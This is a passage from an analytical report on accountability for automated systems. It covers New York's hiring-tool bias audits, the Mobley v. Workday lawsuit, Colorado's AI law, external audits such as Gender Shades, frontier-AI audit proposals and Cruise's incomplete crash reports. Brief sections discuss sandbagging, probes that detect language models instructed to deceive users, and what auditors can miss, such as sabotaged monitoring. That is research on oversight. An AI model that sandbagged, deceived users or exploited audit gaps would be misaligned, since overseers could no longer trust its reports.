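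The figures may not describe the employer that publishes them. In an example in the city's rules, also on American Legal Publishing's site, the vendor gives the auditor data pooled from several employers. The tool selects 48 per cent of the men and 47 per cent of the women, a ratio of 0.979. Bias at one of those employers could easily go undetected in the pooled figures.

### Why silence means so little

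Wright and colleagues tested the law from a job seeker's position. In October and November 2023, about four months after the law took effect, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. They spent up to half an hour on each employer, looking at its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers checked the students' findings and asked the employers to correct any mistakes.

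The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, including 14 reports and 12 notices from the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City. The sample leaned towards professional jobs because it consisted mostly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates. The students also didn't submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send to applicants privately.

Of these employers, 95 per cent had no published audit, but an outsider cannot tell how many of them broke the law. Some may not use hiring software, or may give the software's score too little weight for the law to apply. Others may have posted the report on a page that nobody could find. Others may have paid for an audit, disliked the result and kept it private, which would be a violation. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which researchers can count the employers that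 visibly comply but cannot tell how many of the rest were required to publish an audit.

The cause is that employers have discretion over whether their software is covered. Two companies can use the same product, but only one may have to audit it, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Applicants had no way to check whether those employers were right.

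The audits that employers published looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. However, auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that line, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report with low ratios in two areas before the Cornell study began. The auditors' impressions are not measurements, but employers have a strong reason to hide bad results. An employer that doesn't publish its audit risks a city fine, but publishing a low ratio gives evidence to anyone considering a federal discrimination case, which could cost far more.

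The law did have some effect. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to work by making employers examine what their tools do. They would extend it to any software that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how much weight employers say they give the result, and require employers to file their audits in one public place. Employers would then lose their easiest excuse for not publishing an audit, but someone would still have to find out which employers use the software.

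### The Comptroller's audit of the city

The city could ask employers directly, but it seldom did. In a December 2025 report, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, said the department's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 was ineffective.

The department relied mainly on complaints, so the Comptroller's staff tested whether complaints would reach it by calling the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper, 75 per cent of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Their firm, DCI, sells bias audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper's account of the Comptroller's findings is much the same.

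The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the auditor's independence, the data and methods, and how the company had posted the results. The violations were unconfirmed, but the gap is too wide for differences of opinion to explain. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Even the Comptroller's stricter review did not cover employers that had published no audits, because the department had taken the 32 companies from lists of employers that had.

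The department replied that its resources were limited and that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second claim is unconvincing, since most of the test complaints were misdirected and the department rarely looked for violations on its own initiative. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It would not study why so few people complain, set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or fully investigate the 17 potential violations.

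Sources disagree on whether the department could investigate proactively. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave it no power to do so, while the Comptroller found that it could but rarely did. The department needs no special power to read public websites, but finding out how much weight a recruiter gives to a score is harder without access to the company's records.

Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive department with more money and staff under Commissioner Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

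*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) compares New York's approach with those of other states. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, a ban that Local Law 144 does not include. A Connecticut law due to take effect in October 2027 requires notices but no audits. It lets courts consider an employer's anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, which gives employers a reason to test their software. New York employers lack that reason, since the results they publish may only help their opponents.

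### Mobley v. Workday

Local Law 144 does not apply to vendors, partly because a city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. Federal discrimination law applies nationwide, but Congress wrote it mainly for employers. Derek Mobley's lawsuit tests whether that law also covers the makers of hiring software.

Mobley is a Black man over 40 with a disability. According to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening platform and was rejected for all of them, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. The federal laws against discrimination by race, age and disability apply to employers and their agents. Mobley argued that Workday was bound by these laws because employers had made it their agent by handing it part of their hiring.

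#### The rulings of 2024 and 2025

Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court for Northern California, dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley revise it. In July 2024 she dismissed the revised complaint's claims of intentional discrimination but allowed other claims to proceed. She rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates, as Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains. But she found it plausible that Workday was an agent, so the disparate-impact claims, which require no proof of intent, survived.

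Lin reasoned that if the software recommended some candidates and rejected others, as alleged, it was taking part in the decision and not merely applying the employer's criteria. She contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to sort workers by date of birth and remove everyone over 40, which would not make the spreadsheet's maker the employer's agent.

The distinction is sensible, though the facts may be hard to establish. Chang treats a rejection within minutes as a sign that no human looked at the application, which seems right. But a quick rejection might also come from a simple rule the employer set, such as requiring a particular licence, in which case the software would be much closer to Lin's spreadsheet.

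In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action on the age claim. People must opt in to a collective action, and at this early stage the judge mainly decides whether to notify those who might join. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, so the group could be very large. In July 2025, Lin extended the collective to people screened by features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought the year before. Workday objected that HiredScore was a separate product on a separate platform, but Lin put off deciding whether its scoring worked differently.

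Meanwhile, the federal government was retreating from such cases. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the discrimination laws, supported Mobley's agent theory in April 2024 but removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website in January 2025. In April 2025 an executive order told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Private lawsuits have therefore become more important. Chang, who favours vendor liability, argues that the agent theory doesn't need the commission's support because it rests on the wording of the statute and the ordinary legal meaning of "agent". The July 2024 ruling supports this, since Lin did not base it on the commission's guidance.

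#### The position in late 2026

In January 2026, Workday argued that the federal age law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken that view, though neither binds a court in California. Lin did not accept the argument, and in March Workday asked for permission to appeal. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reported that in June the court also let claims under California law proceed because Workday is headquartered in the state.

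By November 2026 more than 15,000 people had joined the age collective. On 10 November Workday asked Lin to break it up, and to refuse the plaintiffs' request to represent much larger classes of applicants alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports the company's arguments that it made none of the hiring decisions, that each customer chooses which features to switch on, and that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of those who joined. Workday also says the plaintiffs report the same experience, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not.

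Similar outcomes among the people who joined a lawsuit cannot show how the software treated applicants in general. That would require comparing selection rates by age. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not do this because the data handed over in the case does not include applicants' ages. New York's bias audits would not supply those rates, since they don't cover age either.

Workday also argues that whether it acted as an agent can only be decided job by job. This is a serious problem for the plaintiffs, because the agent theory depends on how much of the hiring decision an employer handed to Workday. In 2025 Lin treated the use of Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen people as a single policy that the plaintiffs could challenge together. If she changes her mind, most of the 15,000 would have to sue alone over jobs they might not have got anyway, and few would find a lawyer.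 She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone or that the company was an agent.

### Dividing responsibility between employer and vendor

If Mobley won, employers would remain liable for discrimination in their own hiring, and applicants could also sue the vendor. The vendor is often better able to prevent the harm, because it can test and correct a model that thousands of employers use. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software.

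Chang would decide whether a vendor is liable as an agent by how much of the hiring decision the employer has delegated to it. A vendor whose software rejects people before any human sees them is an agent, while one that supplies a searchable database with no scores is not. If the software only makes recommendations, it depends on whether recruiters really consider them or almost always follow them. A developer that publishes a model for employers to run themselves is not an agent, because the employer has delegated nothing to it.

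Chang argues that an agency relationship requires only the right to control the agent, which an employer can have without seeing how a model works. The employer can switch off the software, change its settings, overrule it or cancel the contract. This argument is persuasive because clients rarely supervise their lawyers' reasoning, yet lawyers are still their agents.

Employers and vendors can each say that someone else made the hiring decision. In New York, an employer can avoid the audit requirement by saying that its recruiters do not rely heavily on the software. Workday's defence in *Mobley* is likewise that recruiters made the decisions. Both may be telling the truth, but the companies hold the records that would settle the matter, and applicants cannot obtain them without suing.

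In January 2026, job applicants sued Eightfold AI, whose software recommends candidates to recruiters, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California law. Those laws regulate companies that compile reports on people, so the plaintiffs do not need to show that Eightfold acted as an employer's agent.

California has adopted the agent theory in its employment regulations. Since October 2025, they have defined an agent to include anyone who carries out a function that employers traditionally perform, even if they use an automated system to do it. A vendor facing claims under California law will therefore find it harder to argue that software cannot make it an agent.

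Vendors and employers can still use contracts to decide which of them ultimately pays. Chang sees this as a practical way to share the risk, and points out that Workday already negotiates such terms with its customers. But large vendors often dictate their contracts, as Cobbe and colleagues found with cloud services, so a small employer may have to pay for a defect it could neither see nor fix.

### Colorado's AI Act

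Colorado's AI Act, which the governor signed in May 2024, would have required both developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in hiring and other important decisions about people. It would also have required yearly impact assessments and a risk management programme. A developer would have owed its duties under the Act without proof that it was an employer's agent.

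Colorado's AI Act never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI challenged it in federal court, and President Trump issued an executive order opposing state AI laws. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said he would not enforce the Act that summer while its replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. LawFuel reports that a federal magistrate judge then froze enforcement at the request of both sides in the xAI case. The legislature passed the replacement by 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the change to complaints from the federal government and industry that the original was too prescriptive.

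The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's challenge delays it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes. It drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, developers and deployers must still disclose information and keep records, and only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

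The replacement is stricter about contracts. Developers and deployers cannot use them to shift responsibility for discrimination claims onto each other, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains. Goodwin suggests the new law's scope and liability rules may lead companies to keep doing assessments it no longer requires. That is plausible for a vendor worried about a case like *Mobley*, but a company that expects nobody to discover any discrimination has less reason to look for it. The law also applies only where software "materially influences" a decision, so a Colorado employer may still be able to argue that its recruiters decided independently.

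## Audits by outsiders, from face recognition to frontier models

An external audit is a check by people outside the company, with or without its cooperation. New York's bias audits begin when an employer hires an auditor, but outsiders can also test a product on their own initiative if they can get access to it. The best-known audit that no company commissioned is a 2018 study of face-analysis software. A follow-up a year later examined whether the companies named in the first study had improved their products.

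### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a photographed face as male or female. The companies sold them through APIs, which let a customer's software send in data and get results back. None of the companies reported its product's accuracy on the standard tests of the time, and Face++ disclaimed any warranty of accuracy in its terms of use.

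Existing collections of test photographs could easily hide a problem with darker-skinned faces, because people with lighter skin made up about 80 per cent of one and 86 per cent of another. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, where women hold an unusually large share of the seats. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, on a six-point scale that doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The researchers put the three lighter types in one group and the three darker types in another. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through each product and counted the mistakes.

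| Product | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

IBM could have advertised its product as 88 per cent accurate even though the product mislabelled a third of darker-skinned women. Looking at sex or skin type separately would also have understated the problem, since Face++ did very well on darker-skinned men.

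The African portraits tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses, which might have explained the gap. To check, the researchers looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members of parliament had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's product labelled everyone there correctly except darker-skinned women, 23.8 per cent of whom it got wrong. Image quality therefore could not fully explain the gap. The researchers could not establish what did, because the companies had not disclosed their training data.

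### What changed at the companies

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test on the versions available in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, which also lowered their overall error rates.

Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had left out. In 2018, Amazon's product mislabelled 31.4 per cent of darker-skinned women, nearly as high a rate as IBM's in 2017. Kairos's mislabelled 22.5 per cent.

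Public naming probably helped, but it may not explain the whole difference. The named companies improved quickly, and they improved most for the group that the audit had singled out. Amazon had plenty of money and expertise, so a lack of resources is unlikely to explain why it lagged. But this was not a controlled experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving as well. There were only five companies, and Buolamwini and Gebru had picked Microsoft and IBM partly for their large market shares, which may have given those two more to lose. The named companies also learned exactly what was wrong with their products, and we can't tell from the comparison how much that information helped and how much embarrassment did.

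The retest also used the same portraits, so a company that knew the test could have improved mainly on well-lit photographs of politicians. Neither study measured errors in everyday use. Both are now old, and their figures don't measure the products these companies sell today.

The conditions also suited publicity unusually well, because anyone could use the products, the fault was easy to explain in a newspaper, and the companies could fix it with a new version. An outsider who suspects that an unreleased model can help people make weapons has none of these advantages.

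### What each kind of access lets an auditor conclude

Buolamwini and Gebru could see only what the software returned, which auditors call black-box access. This access lets auditors conclude that a particular version made certain errors on certain inputs and, with enough inputs, estimate how often it makes them. They can't conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because a more skilful question might have brought it out. The developer can make black-box testing more informative by supplying a version without safety filters, to show what the model could do if those filters failed.

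With white-box access, an auditor can inspect the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and its activations (the values it computes while producing an answer), and may be able to retrain it. Grey-box access is anything between this and seeing only the model's answers, such as seeing the probability the model gave to each word. Auditors can use internal access to look for behaviour they might miss from the answers alone, such as sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test.

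In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose that auditors read test logs, incident reports and records of release decisions, and interview the people involved. Auditors can then find out whether a company followed its own rules and whether it reported only its best test results. They could not learn from the model's weights alone, for example, that a manager had overruled the safety team.

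Auditors may also need records of how a company used its computing hardware. Without those records, they have to take the company's word that it isn't training another large model.

### Can more data make up for less access?

Developers generally resist giving outsiders access to a model's internals. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho asked whether an auditor could make up for limited access with more queries or more computing power. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied how much of the audited model each probe could access, how many queries it had and how large the probe was.

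They tried this on three tasks. In the simplest, the probe estimated a model's fairness gap, meaning the difference between its average prediction for one group and its average for another, on a scale from 0 to 1. The audited models were 1,650 small classifiers trained on artificial data. A larger probe cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and giving a reasonably large probe more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10. Seeing inside the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The smaller improvement makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, so an auditor who sees enough of them already has the information needed.

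For the next task, the researchers imagined a developer that cheats by answering a query with the model's response to a different input. They scored each probe on how well it separated cheating from honest answers, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect result. Probes given only the model's final prediction scored about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries. Adding the raw score behind the prediction and then the model's internal layers raised the average to roughly 0.7. More queries helped only up to about 100 per model.

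An auditor therefore can't catch this kind of fraud just by asking more questions. Buolamwini and Gebru used the same services as ordinary customers, so they had less reason to worry about it than an auditor whom the company has invited in and can recognise.

The last task was to detect lies by four openly available language models with between 24 billion and 72 billion parameters. The models were instructed to deceive users about statements that they otherwise judged correctly. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the models' internals scored 0.90. One with only 100 transcripts and access to a single internal layer scored 0.92, and one with 3,000 transcripts and access to that layer scored 0.98. Access to more layers added very little on average, although one of the four models, Mistral, was an exception.

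These scores fell sharply when the researchers tested the probes on kinds of lie missing from the training data. With the most data and full access, the average dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. The probes for two of the models did no better than guessing on one kind of lie, in which a model facing a harmful request chooses a different answer from its usual one. Extra training data often made the results on new kinds of lie worse, perhaps because the probes had learned the peculiarities of one kind. An auditor can't know in advance how a model might lie, so 0.67 is probably a better guide to a real audit than 0.99.

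Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and developers could use such results to negotiate, with a developer offering more queries if it won't give deeper access to the model. That trade seems reasonable for a bias audit, but it would be a bad one in an audit for deception, and a developer could misuse the fairness result to argue for it there.

The experiments also differ from real audits. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five input features, and the researchers knew the right answers when they trained their probes, whereas an auditor often would not know them. The researchers did not test the value of documents or interviews.

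### Auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues propose regular audits of frontier developers, which they define as companies whose general-purpose models are no more than a year behind the best. The auditors would check whether a company's claims about safety and security are true, and whether its practices meet its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. Several members of the group work for organisations that test AI models or certify products, and so stand to gain if such audits are adopted.

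The audits would cover deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended harmful behaviour; theft of or tampering with models and data; and harm that develops as people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm. The last category includes the harms alleged in *Garcia* and *Raine*. The proposal leaves out slower changes to society, such as the loss of skills among people who rely on AI, so it does little about harms that have no claimant, which courts also struggle to address.

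Auditors would examine the company as a whole because a sound finding about one model can be misleading. The company may have a riskier model that only its staff use. It may change a filter or connect the model to a new tool the week after the audit. Models that are safe alone may be dangerous when combined into an agent that acts over many steps. And if thieves copy the weights from a badly protected server, they can run the model without the public product's safeguards.

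Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What auditors can detect | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outputs from several versions of one system, word probabilities, some documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Anything the company conceals; gaps between its documents and its practice |
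| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Some model internals, samples of logs, decision records, staff from several departments | Careless safety work; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All model internals and training data, any process or decision, continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major secret training runs | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion; compromised hardware |
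| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts what the company says, and might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor checks more independently, and might report having repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. AAL-4 draws on the verification of arms control treaties and is intended for uses such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

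Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and AAL-3 or AAL-4 several million dollars a year. These are small sums for companies that spend billions on computing. But in January 2026 they judged AAL-4 infeasible and AAL-3 very difficult at best, and thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 if serious investment began soon.

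The evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks, and that review has been counted among the first AAL-1 audits. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user, and companies sometimes did not name the evaluators they had used.

The minimum is low. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other industries would not call a check at AAL-1 an audit. Members of the public who hear that a model has "passed an audit" may assume much more than three weeks of testing can show. Financial auditors have the same difficulty, since many people believe a clean audit rules out fraud.

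A second weakness is that AI companies change their products so often that a report can be out of date within days. Under the proposal, each finding would state what it depends on, such as the model version and its filters, and would lapse when one of those changes. Auditors would review slow-changing matters like governance once or twice a year, examine each major release or serious incident as it happened, and monitor the public product automatically. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should cancel a finding.

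### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who wants more work has a reason not to upset the client. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies whose accounts turned out to be fraudulent, as warnings of what can happen when auditors earn most of their money from a few large clients. AI auditors could easily end up in the same position because there are so few frontier developers. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's fees raises doubts about independence, and a specialist AI auditor might find it hard to keep each client below that share.

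The proposal bans fees that depend on the result, but its supporters admit that this isn't enough, because an auditor may still hope to be hired again. They would also require auditors to disclose financial ties, bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. At AAL-3, someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit. The supporters also want progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying for audits in general.

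These rules would help, but the waiting period is hard to apply in a field where many experts have recently worked for a frontier developer and still own its shares. Brundage and colleagues would let such people work on narrow technical questions under someone else's direction. A more thorough solution is for a public body to choose the auditor and pay the fee, possibly with money collected from developers. The company would then have no say in who got the next contract.

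Auditors who work without a contract do not have this conflict. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) classify anyone working under contract as an internal auditor, even someone from another firm. They also find that auditors without a contract struggle to get information and risk retaliation from the company. The most independent auditors therefore tend to have the least access. Legal protection for good-faith testing, which Brundage and colleagues support, would reduce the risk of retaliation but would not give auditors access to company information.

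### What auditors should measure against

A financial auditor checks accounts against detailed rules, and a New York bias auditor at least has a formula to apply. Brundage and colleagues concede that frontier AI has no generally accepted criteria detailed enough to audit against. They would start with what exists, including the law, industry guidance and each company's own safety policies, and have experts fill the gaps. Work on how to conduct audits is further along. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group for organisations that assess AI, has published a standard, AEF-1, that covers auditors' access, independence and freedom to choose their methods.

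Auditing a company against its own policies can reveal broken promises, but it also rewards companies for promising little. A developer whose policy barely mentions self-harm could pass such an audit while its chatbot put teenagers in danger. Auditors therefore also need a standard written by someone outside the company.

Waiting for perfect standards would be a mistake. Buolamwini and Gebru had no official threshold for an acceptable error rate, but the gap between error rates of 34.7 per cent and 0.3 per cent was clearly a problem without one. Auditors can guard against changing their criteria to fit the results by recording in advance what they will measure and what would count as a failure.

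### Protecting secrets

Developers have real secrets to protect. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its safeguards, and the answers to some tests about biological weapons are dangerous. Goyal and colleagues note that even with ordinary API access, researchers have extracted training data and copied some of a model's abilities.

But companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, security testers and potential buyers. Brundage and colleagues propose using many of the same methods, such as having auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, showing the most sensitive material to only a few of them, and making auditors liable for leaks. Software can also let an auditor run tests without either side seeing the other's confidential data. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with a system from the non-profit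 OpenMined, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

A developer can keep information from the public without keeping it from the auditor. Tech Policy Press' *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* suggests that regulators could accept a confidential annex where secrecy is genuinely needed, as long as a meaningful summary is public. Brundage and colleagues would similarly give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

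This answers most of the objection, provided the company does not decide alone what is secret. OpenAI, for example, had the right to redact non-public information from the outside investigators' report on the Hugging Face breach. The proposal would send disputes over access to an independent mediator. Auditors would also draw a negative conclusion when a company withholds evidence without good reason, which would discourage developers from claiming that everything is confidential.

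### Who acts on the results

Even an excellent audit only provides evidence. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with examples of audits by journalists, regulators, law firms, consultants and campaign groups. They concluded that only some audits lead to any accountability, and that recalls, redesigns, new rules and similar results are fairly uncommon. *Gender Shades* is therefore not typical of what happens after researchers publish an audit.

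Audits outside universities seem to have more effect. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025), which discusses the same research, describes significant sanctions as a frequent result of such audits, and gives the example of the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which fined TikTok for misusing children's data. The Commissioner's Office could both investigate and impose the fine, while academic researchers depend on a regulator, a customer or a newspaper taking an interest.

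Audits can also do harm. Birhane and colleagues warn of "audit-washing", in which a powerful company uses an audit to look accountable without changing anything. A company could easily use a favourable AAL-1 report this way, especially if the public saw only a summary.

Brundage and colleagues propose, among other measures, a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal. It would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from auditors who did poor work. That would make audits more reliable, but the body would have power only over auditors and could not stop a developer from releasing a model that had failed an audit.

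The proposal relies largely on customers and insurers to put pressure on developers. Governments could refuse to buy unaudited systems for uses such as health care and defence, and insurers could charge unaudited companies more or decline to cover them. A government could introduce the purchasing rule without waiting for a new regulator. These measures would work best against a company that wants government contracts or needs insurance. A rich developer that sells mainly to consumers could do without both, and it can also decline to be audited unless a law requires audits, as a bill now before Congress would.

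## Responsibility inside the company, from Cruise to the AI labs

Auditors and regulators depend on what a company's own staff notice, write down and pass on. Outsiders rarely see this process, but a crash in San Francisco in October 2023 revealed how it worked at Cruise, a robotaxi company about 79 per cent owned by General Motors (GM). By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees had heard that one of the company's driverless cars had dragged an injured woman along the street. Cruise then briefed its regulators but did not mention the dragging.

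Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out why. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, and Cruise (2024) published the firm's report in January 2024. The report is the fullest account of what happened inside the company, but the firm was working for the companies it investigated and did not interview the regulators.

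### What Cruise knew, and when

At 9.29 pm on 2 October, a Nissan hit a woman on a pedestrian crossing and threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked but ran over her. Its software had lost track of her and registered a collision on the car's side. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull out of traffic after such a collision, so the car set off with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. It could have gone up to 100 feet, according to the software engineer Dan Luu's notes on the report, but it stopped because one wheel was spinning against her leg and the software wrongly registered this as a faulty sensor.

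Cruise's first video of the crash ended before the car dragged the pedestrian. Early news reports blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan, so executives spent much of the night working out how to correct them. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood on the road, and by 2.23 am the pictures were in a company database. The full 45-second video had been ready since 2.14 am, but Cruise's system alerted nobody until 6.28 am.

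| Time on 3 October | Event |
|---|---|
| 3.45 am | Matt Wood, director of systems integrity, tells a chat channel of 77 people that the car drove on after the collision, and says he believes the woman was underneath |
| 6.00 am | More than 100 people attend a crisis meeting that discusses the dragging |
| 6.45 am | Senior leaders, including the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, discuss it and leave the press statement unchanged |
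| 10.30 am | Cruise briefs the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator |
| 11.30 am | Cruise briefs California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars |
| 12.05 pm | Engineers present a chart of the car's movements to a second crisis meeting, and soon afterwards to senior leaders |
| 1.40 pm | Cruise sends NHTSA the full video |
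| 2.37 pm | Cruise files a written crash report with NHTSA that omits the dragging |
| 3.30 pm | City transport, police and fire officials watch the full video and ask about the dragging |

The communications team kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, although the team's senior members knew by then that it had not. Aaron McLear, who led the team, believed that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press". Even if he was right, that would justify saying nothing but would not justify repeating a false statement.

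### What the regulators heard

Cruise planned to play the full video at the briefings, let it "speak for itself" and answer any questions. At the NHTSA meeting, Wood's home internet connection kept failing, and the regulators did not see the whole video clearly. Nobody told them what they had missed, yet the team had prepared answers about the car's movement. Cruise's deputy general counsel, Alicia Fenrick, had called it the "biggest issue candidly" in notes from the preparatory meeting.

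The DMV briefing went much the same way. The department later learned about the dragging from another government agency, and did not receive the full video until 13 October. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid rides, received it on 19 October. One of its analysts said in a sworn statement (CPUC, 2023) that a Cruise employee had told her by phone that the car stopped immediately. She said he did not mention the dragging or offer a video. Quinn Emanuel found internal messages supporting the employee's claim that he did offer one. Even if he did, the analyst had no reason to suspect that the video would differ from his account.

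The written reports are harder to excuse, because a bad connection cannot explain what they left out. NHTSA asks on its form for "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". The first report was due within a day, and a paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted it. He sent the draft for approval to colleagues, including two lawyers who did know, and nobody suggested adding the dragging.

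For the ten-day report, Cruise let the paralegal decide alone whether anything had changed. He asked colleagues for updates on the incident, particularly the woman's condition. One replied that there were none, meaning he had no news of her health. The paralegal took this to mean there were no updates of any kind and filed a report saying there was nothing new. Cruise first described the dragging in a written report to NHTSA in early November, after GM had urged its chief legal officer to look into the matter.

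### Did Cruise mean to mislead?

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive. It blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video within hours and shown it to city officials, which suggests it was not trying to hide the dragging from the DMV. This argument is good for the briefings but weaker for the written reports.

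In November 2024, Cruise accepted a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes a deferred prosecution agreement that lets prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms within three years. Cruise took responsibility for an offence that includes this intent, which its own investigators had not found. However, no court tested the evidence, and a company may accept such a charge to avoid a trial.

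The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) explains that a company can break the commission's rule against misleading it by leaving out essential facts, whatever the company intended. This standard is well suited to large companies, where many people may know something and each assumes that somebody else has reported it.

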